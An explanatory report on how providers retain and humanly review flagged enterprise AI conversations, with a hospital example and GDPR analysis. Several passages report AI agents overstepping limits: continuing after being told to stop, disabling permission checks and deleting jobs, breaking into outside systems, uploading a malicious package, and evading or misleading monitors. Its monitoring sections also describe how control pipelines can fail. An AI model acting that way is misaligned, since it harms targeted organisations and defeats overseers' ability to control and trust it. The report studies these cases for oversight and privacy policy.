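# Human review of flagged enterprise AI conversations: privacy and confidentiality costs

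## How a confidential document reaches a human reviewer

Companies that sell AI models to businesses monitor how customers use them. Software checks first, and when it flags an exchange as possible misuse, or as a sign that an AI agent has overstepped its instructions, a person may have to read the exchange to find out what happened. This is called human review. An enterprise assistant is an AI model that a company uses under a business contract, through an app, an office suite or a programming interface (API). It works on emails, contracts, source code and patient records, so the reviewer may see those as well as what an employee typed.

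In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began to require that everything businesses sent to its most capable models be stored for 30 days, even where their contracts had ruled storage out. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it did this because some attacks only become visible across many requests. Customers in regulated industries objected. By late November, Anthropic was testing an alternative in which customers keep the records in their own cloud storage and investigate the alerts themselves (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*).

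### From prompt to reviewer

Suppose an analyst at a hospital group is working on the purchase of a smaller clinic chain. (The steps in this invented example follow what providers publish.) The analyst asks the company's assistant to summarise the email thread about the deal. The thread's attachments are a draft purchase agreement, a memo from the group's outside lawyers, a spreadsheet of malpractice claims that names patients, and a security firm's report on how its testers broke into the clinics' network.

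Before the analyst's one-line request reaches the model, the assistant fetches the relevant emails and files and adds their text to the prompt, in this case a few hundred pages written by other people. Microsoft documents this kind of retrieval for models it sells through its Azure cloud. The service retrieves data from a source the customer has connected, and the model then processes the enlarged prompt.

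A classifier, an automated system that scores content for signs of misuse or harm, runs on the prompt and the reply. Microsoft's classifiers sort harmful content into categories and assign severity levels. Another component scores patterns of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour looks intentional, as with repeated jailbreak attempts (attempts to get a model past its safety rules). The break-in report lists unpatched servers and the commands that opened them, which a classifier can score as preparation for an attack. The session is then flagged (marked as possibly needing review), although nobody has yet found anything wrong.

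Retention means keeping prompts and responses after the model has answered, and providers differ on whether it begins before a flag or because of one. By default, OpenAI logs all use of its API for up to 30 days, and the logs may contain prompts and responses, so the analyst's file could be stored whether or not the classifier flags it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers other companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps only flagged traffic for OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock but all traffic for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with a temporary exemption for some customers. A flag can also extend retention, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years. A copy kept that long would still exist after the deal had closed or collapsed, and it would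 show what the hospital group was willing to pay.

At Microsoft, another AI model usually checks a flagged conversation first. A human reviews it if that check falls short of a confidence threshold in a complex context, or if no automated check is available. Automated checks can settle crude abuse and obvious false alarms, so the conversations that reach people probably lean towards professional work that looks odd, such as a report on a break-in written during an acquisition.

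The reviewer opens the record. To tell whether those commands served an attacker or a buyer's due diligence, the reviewer has to know who commissioned the report and why, which the emails about the deal explain. Those emails clear the analyst, but they are also what the hospital group most wanted to keep confidential. The reviewer closes the case as a false alarm, and the group might never learn of the review, because the notice that Microsoft describes follows confirmed abuse.

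### What one flag exposes

A flag gives reviewers access to everything sent to the model and returned by it in one session, including retrieved documents. Anthropic's two-year rule applies to the whole flagged "chat or session", not only the offending sentence. Microsoft's reviewers look up individual requests, but this may expose almost as much. The model stores nothing between requests, so a chat application typically resends the earlier turns with each new one, and the last request in a long session can contain most of what came before.

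So the reviewer in the hospital case sees the patients' data in the claims spreadsheet, the lawyers' advice, and the emails in which colleagues argued about the price. None of these patients, lawyers, and colleagues used the assistant, so they had no chance to read its terms or leave something out, and they never saw any privacy notice the analyst clicked through.

An agent, a model that carries out a task through a long series of actions, adds even more company information to the record. Suppose the analyst had asked for a plan to merge the two companies' computer systems and left an agent to work on it overnight. It might have gone through several mailboxes, the support tickets and the code repository, where configuration files sometimes contain passwords. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) draws a similar contrast between a model that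 processes one customer-service transcript and an agent that moves through a company's systems, and reports that Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 for coding projects lasting several days. An agent's transcript can also combine personnel files, legal advice and source code that a company keeps in separate places with separate permissions. On Anthropic's hosted agent service, those transcripts persist until the customer deletes them.

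Unfortunately, detecting some problems can require the long record. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that carries on after the user has told it to stop, which a check of each exchange on its own could miss. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* makes the same argument about misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. A flag on an agent can therefore expose hours of work to review in which the employee did nothing questionable.

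### Four possible readers

Who opens the file depends largely on where the hospital group bought the model, and it can change without the analyst noticing. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that Bedrock customers could use the model only if they let their prompts and outputs go to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review. By November, AWS had relabelled that setting as legacy. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now reviews the content itself and does not send it to the model's maker.

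When a business buys directly from the company that built the model, that company's staff are the likely readers. At Anthropic, a small set of approved reviewers may read a conversation after a flag or through another controlled route. Their findings can lead the company to restrict the account or make a report where the law requires one. Reviewers also learn commercially valuable information. A dishonest reviewer who read about an unannounced acquisition could trade in the shares of either company, and a software firm might reasonably worry about showing its unreleased code to a business that sells coding tools.

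Review by staff at a cloud host such as Microsoft, AWS or Google is less of a change for the customer, which has often already entrusted the host with its data. But a host can suspend more than the AI service. Google Cloud may suspend a customer's access to its AI platform or to Google Cloud services for severe, repeated or unaddressed abuse. If the hospital group runs its appointment system on the same cloud, a reviewer's misreading could lead it to lose that system as well as its assistant.

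Outside contractors are the readers a customer is least likely to expect. In July 2026, ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, captured a passage in which OpenAI allows both its own employees and "specialized third-party contractors" to access stored API data. Usercentrics, a privacy-software vendor, summarises OpenAI's terms as letting contractors look for misuse in API and ChatGPT Team conversations, and lists no such access for ChatGPT Enterprise. Contractors presumably can only label what they read and send the labels back to OpenAI, not close accounts, but they could leak confidential material. In its data processing addendum, OpenAI (2024) undertook to put everyone working on its behalf under a duty of confidentiality. However, the customer does not choose the contractors and would probably have to pursue a leak through OpenAI.

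The reader may also be a colleague in the customer's own security or compliance team, which is where Anthropic's customer-held arrangement sends alerts. A colleague can settle the matter in a five-minute call to the analyst, and may already be one of the few people who know about the deal. A colleague can also start disciplinary proceedings. This is usually the safest reader for the company, but the analyst may disagree if the same session included a question about medical leave or a draft complaint about a manager.

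### Privacy and confidentiality

Privacy concerns the interests of the people a document describes. Confidentiality is a duty to keep information secret, such as the duty a lawyer owes a client, a hospital owes a patient, or an employee owes an employer. The purchase price in the analyst's thread is confidential but raises no privacy question, because it describes no person. If the analyst mentions a migraine to the assistant, that remark is private, though the analyst has no duty to keep it secret. A patient's malpractice file is both private and confidential.

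The difference affects the choice of safeguard. Masking names gives the patients considerable protection but does little to hide the deal, which a reader could identify from the number of clinics, the region and the month. The hospital group may also choose to reveal its own bid, but it cannot simply consent on a patient's behalf to the disclosure of that patient's information.

Some confidentiality duties restrict who may read a document, however careful the reader is. Anthropic reports hearing from customers, especially in regulated industries, that the reviewer needs to be one of their own people, because rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. If an outside reviewer reads a hospital group's legal memo and soon forgets it, this does little harm to anyone's privacy, but the hospital group may still have breached a duty not to disclose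 the memo.

### Four promises that sound alike

Providers respond to these worries by promising not to train on the data, not to retain it, not to let humans read it, or to store it in a chosen place. Buyers often mistake one promise for another, but a provider can keep any one of them without making the others.

A promise not to train means that the customer's text will not be used to build future models, so the hospital group need not fear that its bid will surface in an answer to a competitor. The text may still be kept in a log, and a person may still read it. Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule while maintaining that it had never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and the two are compatible. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, makes the point for law firms, hospitals and banks that a company may well hold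 their data even if it doesn't train on it.

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract term under which the provider does not keep prompts or responses after answering, with stated exceptions. Anthropic's exceptions include content that its automated safety systems have flagged, which is the analyst's situation. Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review. Some features, such as batch jobs and uploaded files, also store data by design. At Anthropic, a customer who uses these features loses ZDR coverage for that data and gets no error message.

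A provider can store content and still bar people from reading it. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a customer for particular models after written notice, and it has two fallback modes. In the first, it keeps the content encrypted on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. In the second, which it uses only to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. Even the first mode restricts only human access. Software still has to open the text to scan it, and according to the DeepLearning.AI article, attackers can steal and courts can demand anything on a server.

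The term "zero data retention" (ZDR) can be misleading. Google Cloud may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days on models it classes as its own frontier models. For customers with a negotiated master agreement, it describes those logs as meeting ZDR standards because they stay inside the customer's environment and Google has no contractual right to have people review them. Those may be good terms, but they promise only limits on where the logs are kept and who may read them, and the data can still be retained for up to 30 days.

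A provider can store data in one country and process it in another. Under Microsoft's "Global" option, stored data stays in the geography the customer designates, but the model may process prompts and responses in any geography where Microsoft has deployed it. OpenAI offers storage in Australia, Canada and Japan, among other countries, but does not offer to run the model there. The server's location also does not determine where the reviewer works. Microsoft separately commits that, for deployments in the European Economic Area, the employees who may read flagged content are also located there.

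## Deciding whether a person needs to read flagged conversations

The reviewer in the hospital example read confidential deal documents and found nothing wrong. The review still had some value, because a provider acting on the flag alone might have cut off the hospital group's access over a routine security report. Whether that justified exposing the documents depends on how often reviewers find real misuse and whether software could have cleared the analyst just as well.

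### What a reader adds

Microsoft allows approved customers to opt out of human review, but warns them that without it "detection of potential abuse may be less accurate". It doesn't say how much less accurate, or whether the errors would be missed abuse or false alarms. It advises these customers to be ready to answer abuse notices to avoid an interruption of service. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a system that doesn't need its own staff to look at flagged conversations, but wrote that human review still helps to confirm misuse and weed out false alarms. Both companies seem to think that human review helps, but that for some customers their own employees don't need to do it.

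Confirming misuse can involve more than checking whether a classifier was right. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the investigation that followed confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. A targeted organisation would want to know whether the attackers had got into its systems or only tried to, which a classifier's score doesn't show.

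People can also find misuse that nobody has built a classifier for. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic that used Claude to produce radio scripts, posts and staff contracts. Most of the content looked like the work of a local journalist. Anthropic found the network after a tip from outside researchers, then built automated detection based on how the operation behaved. A provider that lets its staff open only flagged conversations would have needed an exception to pursue that tip.

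Finally, a provider that has read the flagged conversations can better explain a suspension. OpenAI says in *Transparency & content moderation* that it considers the severity of a violation and any earlier violations, among other things, before acting, and that its team may review flagged content to decide what to do. A customer who appeals can supply more information. An appeal is much easier for both sides to argue if somebody knows what the customer did. If the provider gave only a category such as "cyber misuse", the hospital group would have to guess which of the day's sessions had caused the problem.

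### Harm spread over many conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that checking each exchange on its own misses serious misuse. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes somebody who asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Together, these questions might be preparation for an attack or part of a system administrator's routine work, so linking conversations can create new false alarms as well as catch misuse that separate checks would miss.

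An operation that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 shows how far attackers can divide up their work. According to the September threat report, its Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted roughly fifty organisations in fields such as healthcare, finance and energy, along with several government agencies. A lead agent split the reconnaissance among other agents, which worked in parallel. The operators saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that each session could resume where an earlier one had stopped. They took bulk student data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. A reviewer who opened one session could easily have seen only a fragment of the campaign, such as the debugging of one tool.

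None of the report's hacking cases involved Fable or Mythos, the models covered by Anthropic's June 2026 retention rule. These cases show that attackers spread work across sessions, but not that Anthropic needed the rule to catch them. Anthropic called retention "essential" in a risk report quoted by Axios. But according to its *Covered Models*, eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models without retention, with real-time classifiers still running. Anthropic apparently accepts the added risk for some customers for a limited time.

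Stolen credentials make detection harder because the thief's requests arrive under a legitimate customer's name. Anthropic describes criminals who used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a lone hacktivist who worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, mixing the traffic with the key owners' own. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, adds that some attackers have used a stolen account or key against the customer who owned it. Anthropic caught several of them only by looking across many requests. If someone stole the hospital group's key, the group would want the activity flagged. But a reviewer at the provider might struggle to tell the thief from the analyst, whereas the group's own security team could check who had been working that night.

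Reviewers may have to work out whether an agent did more than its user asked. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, gives the example of an agent that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database. Reviewers need a record to judge this, because they have to compare an instruction with an action that may have come hours later. ai.rud.is recounts a case at Anthropic in which an employee's agent started sub-agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because nobody had logged the session.

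These are good arguments for keeping records and letting software compare them, but weaker ones for human reading, since no person could search a million conversations for links. Human reading also exposes more when it happens, because confirming a pattern across forty sessions may require opening all forty, and they may belong to several employees.

### How rare misuse produces false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier mostly flags innocent people if what it looks for is rare enough. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any provider.

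Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its classifier flags 90% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the others. This gives 9 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Reading all the flagged conversations at ten minutes each would take about 21 people a full working day.

A second automated check, such as an AI model that reads each flagged conversation in full, could filter the flags before a person reads them. If it passed on 90% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones, about 28 conversations would remain, including about 8 true flags, and one person could read them all in under five hours.

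| Harmful conversations a day | After which check | Flags left | Real | False | Harmful ones missed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Classifier | about 1,009 | 9 | about 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 | Second check | about 28 | about 8 | about 20 | about 2 |
| 1 | Classifier | about 1,001 | 0.9 | about 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 | Second check | about 21 | 0.8 | about 20 | 0.2 |

The second check misses roughly one more harmful conversation a day, but it keeps about 980 innocent ones from being read by people. That seems worthwhile if the missed conversation is a clumsy attempt at fraud, but it's much harder to accept if the conversation concerns a biological weapon. For that category, a provider might reasonably set the second check to send more conversations to human readers.

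When misuse is ten times rarer, the number of false flags hardly changes, because they come from innocent conversations. Reviewers now open about 21 conversations a day and find misuse in fewer than one. The chance that reading a flagged conversation uncovers misuse falls from about 29% to about 4%, although neither automated check has become less accurate.

The assumption that the second check passes only 2% of false flags may be optimistic. Conversations that the classifier wrongly flagged tend to look like misuse, so another model could make the same mistake. If the second check passed 10%, people would read about 108 conversations a day in the first scenario, and 100 of them would be innocent. The 90% catch rate is also optimistic because it covers only harm that is visible within a single conversation. Much of the work in the campaign against fifty organisations might not have been visible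 in any one conversation.

The human reader contributes at the end of this process. If the provider automatically suspended every account behind the last 28 flags, and each account belonged to a different customer, it would cut off about 20 innocent customers a day.

### What the providers have published

To replace these invented numbers with real ones, a customer would need to know how often the provider flags business conversations, what share of the flags prove correct, how often two human reviewers agree, and how often the AI that screens flags agrees with them. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic give none of these figures in the documents that describe their monitoring of business customers. Anthropic does publish moderation reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, but they cover only certain features of its Claude.ai service.

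Most of the available figures come from companies' own tests and their monitoring of their own staff. OpenAI ran an AI monitor over its internal coding agents for five months. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor covered tens of millions of agent sessions and sent human teams about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by deliberate testing. People therefore had to look at no more than about one session in ten thousand. No alert reached the highest severity level. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but this comparison would not reveal problems that both the monitor and the employees missed.

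Anthropic's internal monitoring has a similar structure. ai.rud.is reports that a second stage filters out false alarms and leaves about 50 agent sessions a week for researchers to read. But the monitor that feeds it samples 25% of one kind of agent traffic and only 0.2% of another, so researchers read few sessions partly because the monitor checks so little of the traffic.

Anthropic ran a much larger search after the discovery that Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during security tests. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan picked out. The review found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, and no others as serious. No team of people could have read 9.2 million transcripts. However, an earlier automated search had missed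 a set of relevant transcripts, including one of the four incidents. Anthropic noticed this only while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator.

These figures show that two automated stages can reduce an enormous volume of conversations to few enough for people to review. They provide little evidence of how accurate those stages would be at a law firm or a hospital, where more innocent conversations might look suspicious.

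### Whether automated review is now enough

OpenAI has gone furthest towards ending its own staff's reading of flagged conversations. In August 2026 it previewed Private Safety Processing, in which its systems look for patterns across related interactions and send the company only the category and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI's staff do not see the content, even after a flag. The announcement includes no error rates.

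Using an AI reviewer has several advantages. The test runs in which Claude models broke into real systems each lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, and a person would probably skim a record that long, while an AI reviewer can read all of it. An AI reviewer also has no brokerage account to trade on confidential information and no friends at a competitor to share it with. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company monitors all external traffic in which its GPT-6 Astra model uses tools for misaligned behaviour, which would be impossible with human readers.

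But a model under review can mislead the model reviewing it. In the most serious of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later found in tests that new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed this incident because the reasoning misled them, but that its live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors during sabotage tasks, though this evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try.

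Human readers can make the same mistake. In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said. Anthropic changed its view after a slower investigation, in which researchers reran the model from points in the transcript with altered evidence and examined its internal activity. A reviewer with ten minutes per flag might well have accepted the original explanation too.

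Automated systems can also stop working without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on traffic from the about 50,000 outside workers who rate and test its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the same setting turned off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later ran an AI classifier over the transcripts it had kept. According to ai.rud.is, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts that did not come from deliberate testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

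That failure is a reason to have people check the system, but not necessarily to have them read customers' conversations. A daily test of each route, using a prompt the classifier should block, would probably have revealed the fault within a day. Providers can test AI reviewers similarly, by giving them and human experts the same invented cases and comparing their verdicts.

On this evidence, software is good enough to dismiss most flags, but no provider has published evidence that it is good enough to decide alone that a hospital should lose its assistant. The remaining doubtful cases often depend on a fact outside the conversation, such as whether the clinic chain had authorised the break-in test. A reviewer at the provider may not find that fact in the transcript, but the customer can usually supply it. OpenAI's design relies on this by letting a customer who disputes an enforcement decision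 choose to share the relevant material. But a wrongly accused customer may feel forced to disclose the conversation it wanted to protect.

### When a reading is justified

A provider or a customer's security team could reasonably ask for all of the following before anyone opens a flagged conversation:

- The result could change what somebody does, such as suspending an account, warning a victim or reporting a crime. Curiosity about how the classifier is performing doesn't qualify, because test cases can answer that.
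- An automated check has examined the whole conversation and either could not settle the matter or pointed to a step that would seriously affect the customer. A specific and credible tip from outside can take the place of a flag.
- Nothing less intrusive would answer the question. A call to the customer's security contact often will, and sometimes a summary or a redacted text is enough. The call is a bad idea if the contact may be involved or if it could alert an attacker.
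- The suspected harm is serious enough for the odds. If 29% of readings find real misuse, a provider can defend them for attempted fraud. At 4%, it would need to suspect something much worse, such as work on a weapon or a break-in under way. Providers should know this percentage for their own reviews, and customers should ask for it.

The hospital analyst's session fails the third test. Nothing suggested a stolen key or an attempt to bypass the model's rules, and one call to the group's security team would have settled the matter. If an agent using the group's key had instead started running the break-in report's commands against another hospital's servers at three in the morning, the provider would have had good reason to stop the agent and read the session immediately.

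## Establishing what data-protection law allows

A provider can have a good safety reason to read a conversation but no legal right to do so. In the EU, that right depends mostly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers information about any identified or identifiable person. Suppose the hospital group is a private Irish company that buys its assistant directly from a provider in California. The GDPR then protects information about the patients in the claims spreadsheet, the colleagues who argued over the price, and the analyst, but not the price itself. Separate rules on privilege give the lawyers' memo further protection.

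### Whose purpose the review serves

The hospital group first has to work out who is responsible for the review. The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Article 28 allows a processor to act only on the controller's documented instructions. Under Article 28(10), a processor that oversteps by deciding for itself why and how to use the data counts as a controller for that part of the work. The provider could therefore be a processor when its model summarises the email thread, but a controller when one of its employees reads the thread the next day.

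Providers generally describe themselves as processors. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) names the customer as controller and Anthropic as processor. Microsoft's *GDPR & Generative AI* (2024), a guide for public bodies, gives Microsoft the same role for most of its online services, including generative AI. These labels matter to some extent, but regulators look at who actually makes the decisions.

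The provider arguably reviews conversations on the customer's behalf. The hospital group has its own duty to keep personal data secure, and it would want to know if a thief were using its key. Under Anthropic's addendum, the company's work for customers includes maintaining the "quality, security, and integrity" of the service. The provider wrote these terms, but a customer that reads and accepts them can adopt them as its instructions. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic lists an outside firm, Nutun, as a subprocessor (a processor's subcontractor) for trust and safety work, so Anthropic seems to regard at least some of this work as done for its customers.

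The case that the provider is acting for itself looks stronger for the 30-day retention rule. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* described retention and review as "part of our safety work". The research firm Forrester noted in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that customers could not opt out. It is hard to call retention the customer's instruction when the customer's contract had ruled it out. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, also treats some decisions as too important to leave to a processor, including how long to keep the data and who may see them (Guidelines 07/2020). The provider made both decisions when it set the 30-day rule.

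Two clauses in Anthropic's addendum raise further doubts. The first lets Anthropic keep customer data after a contract ends where this is "necessary to combat harmful use of the Services". But Article 28 requires a processor to delete or return the data, as the customer chooses, unless EU or national law requires storage. The second bars Anthropic from combining a customer's personal data with data from other sources, except where data-protection law allows it. Anthropic may have to combine data from several customers to catch an attacker who spreads work over their accounts, and it would then need to show that the exception applies.

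Anthropic could reply that nobody has to use its most capable models, and that a customer who chooses one after reading the retention rule has instructed Anthropic to apply it. This argument is fair if the customer knew the rule and had a workable alternative. It is much weaker if the hospital group got the model through another software vendor, because, as Forrester warns, the vendor could switch to that model overnight.

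The answer changes what each side has to do:

| Duty | If the provider is a processor | If the provider is a controller |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for the reading | The hospital group needs one | The provider needs one, and the group needs one for handing over the data |
| Informing patients and staff | The group does it | Both do it, unless an exemption applies |
| Requests from people for their data | The group answers, with the provider's help | The provider answers for what it holds |
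| Limiting the review | The group can give instructions, though the provider may then refuse to supply the service | The group can negotiate or stop sending data |
| Outside reviewers | The group must authorise them, at least in general terms | The provider chooses them |

The two companies could also be joint controllers, in which case Article 26 requires them to agree on who does what.

The provider is probably a processor when it checks the hospital group's traffic for a stolen key. It is probably a controller when it imposes retention against the customer's wishes, links the accounts of different customers, or chooses to report a user to the police. The hospital group should ask the provider to state its role in writing for each activity, because a single label for the whole service may well be wrong for some of them.

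### Finding a legal basis

Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Consent is a poor fit because the patients have never dealt with the provider and employees can't easily refuse something their employer asks for. The most likely basis is legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f). Whoever relies on it has to identify a real interest, show that human review is necessary for it, and check that the interests of the people in the documents don't outweigh it. Public hospitals can't use this basis for their public tasks and would need to rely on a task laid down in law instead.

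The first step is usually easy because the GDPR's preamble recognizes preventing fraud and protecting networks as legitimate interests. Many reviews would fail the second step. The analyst's review would fail because a phone call could have settled the matter. The third step depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. An employee who has read a clear notice might expect a security check, but a patient who once sued a clinic would be unlikely to expect an AI company's reviewer to see the file.

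The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, gives a little support to the argument that the law obliges providers to monitor conversations. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. In the preamble, the possible precautions include "abuse detection mechanisms", and providers are expected to follow up cases of misuse in full compliance with privacy law. This helps to show that abuse monitoring serves a legitimate interest, but it does not oblige anyone to read unrelated business material, such as an email thread about an acquisition.

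Article 5 also bars the provider from later using the conversation for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. According to Forrester, Anthropic committed to using the retained data only for safety, but that could include suspending an attacker, testing a new classifier on real conversations, and publishing a threat report. The hospital group might accept the first of these uses and refuse the others.

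The same article allows storage only as long as the purpose requires. Anthropic's two-year limit for flagged sessions may be reasonable for an attack still under investigation, but is much harder to justify for a false alarm. Once the reviewer has cleared the analyst, the provider has little reason to keep the hospital group's documents.

### Health records

Article 9 bans the use of data on health, religion, ethnicity, trade-union membership and other such matters unless one of its exceptions applies. Legitimate interests are not one of those exceptions, so a review that satisfies Article 6 can still breach Article 9.

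Hospitals usually rely on the exception for providing care and managing health services. Under Article 9(3), this exception applies only if the person handling the data, or a professional responsible for it, has a duty of secrecy under the law or official professional rules. It covers a doctor who uses the assistant to draft a discharge letter, and probably also a provider acting as the hospital's processor. It is doubtful that it covers the provider's employee who reads the letter to look for a hacker, because that employee has typically signed only a confidentiality agreement. The hospital could argue that its own professionals remain responsible, but this works only if the employee actually acts on the hospital's instructions.

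A provider that claims a controller's freedom over its safety reviews has a weaker right to read patient records, because it needs an exception of its own. It can't realistically get explicit consent from patients it doesn't know. The exception for substantial public interest requires a specific law, and the one for legal claims would cover only some cases.

Anthropic's addendum lists "None" under special categories of data, such as health data. If a hospital signed the addendum unchanged and then sent patient records, the contract would describe the hospital's processing incorrectly. The hospital should negotiate a different entry or keep patient data out of the service.

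The problem with the claims spreadsheet started earlier, when the clinic chain sent it to a buyer with patients' names still in it. The chain should have removed the names first, because nobody needs them to estimate what it might owe in damages.

### Minimisation and security

Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into their systems. By default, a system should limit how much data it uses, how long it keeps that data, and how many people can open it. A review tool that shows every reviewer the whole session from the start is hard to reconcile with these limits. A tool is much easier to defend if it shows the flagged passage first and requires reviewers to give a reason before they see more.

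Article 32 requires security that matches the risk, which can be an argument for or against review. Monitoring can reveal a stolen key, but every reviewer with access is another person who could leak a patient's file. In its addendum, Anthropic commits to give employees only the access their jobs require, log what they open, and tell the customer about a security breach within 48 hours of learning of it. The hospital group would then have 72 hours to notify the Irish regulator, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

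A reviewer who opens a session out of curiosity has caused a breach even if they tell no one. The group will probably learn of it only if someone at the provider checks the access logs.

### Whether redacted conversations are still personal data

A provider might hope to avoid many of these duties by masking names before anyone reads a conversation. The leading ruling on this is *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. It applied the data-protection rules for EU institutions, which courts interpret in the same way as the GDPR.

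The case followed the 2017 failure of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that dealt with the failure, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed 1,104 of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, with a random code in place of each author's name. Only the SRB could match the codes to the names. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte might receive their comments.

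The Court held that the coded comments remained personal data for the SRB but might not be personal data for Deloitte, provided Deloitte could not undo the coding or identify the people who wrote them in some other way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information. The SRB should still have named Deloitte as a possible recipient, because the duty to inform people depends on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the comments.

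The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) apply the ruling differently to processors and independent recipients. When a company handles data on a controller's behalf, whether the data is personal depends on the controller's ability to identify people. In one of the EDPB's examples, a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis. The retailer can identify the customers, so the records are personal data for the agency too. In another, a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute, which decides for itself how to use them. Whether the excerpts are personal data for the institute depends on its own ability to identify patients.

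If the provider is the hospital group's processor, the GDPR still applies to the conversation even with the patients' names masked, as long as the group can identify the patients. Masking could take the conversation outside the GDPR only if the provider is an independent controller, a role that providers tend to disclaim.

Even an independent provider would often fail the test. It knows which company holds the account, and a conversation may mention a rare illness, a patient's age, and the month of an operation. The criteria in the EDPB's draft are whether somebody could isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something about the person from it. A long conversation in ordinary language gives a reader many chances to do so. Masking the patients' names doesn't hide the identity of the analyst, whom the reviewer may need to identify before acting on the flag. *The Court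 of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), a press release from the Court, states that personal opinions are necessarily closely linked to the person who expresses them. If the analyst tells the assistant that the finance director is overpaying, that is personal data about the analyst as well as the director.

Masking is still worthwhile because it reduces the harm human review can cause and helps satisfy Articles 25 and 32. But the hospital group should assume the GDPR still applies and should mention the provider in its privacy notices.

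These rules could still change. The EDPB's guidelines are a draft, and the consultation ran until 30 October (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). The European Commission has also proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, based on what *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) describes as the Commission's own interpretation of the ruling. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced the member states' position on the wider proposal (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the current definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, the kind of coding the SRB used (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, so a company that sets up a review now should plan around the existing definition.

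### Reviewers in other countries

If the hospital group's conversations are stored on a server in Frankfurt and an employee of the Californian provider opens one in San Francisco, the GDPR treats this as a transfer of personal data out of the EU, even if no one copies a file. The sender then needs a legal route for the transfer, such as a European Commission finding that the destination protects data adequately. Without such a finding, companies usually sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses and assess whether local law would undermine them.

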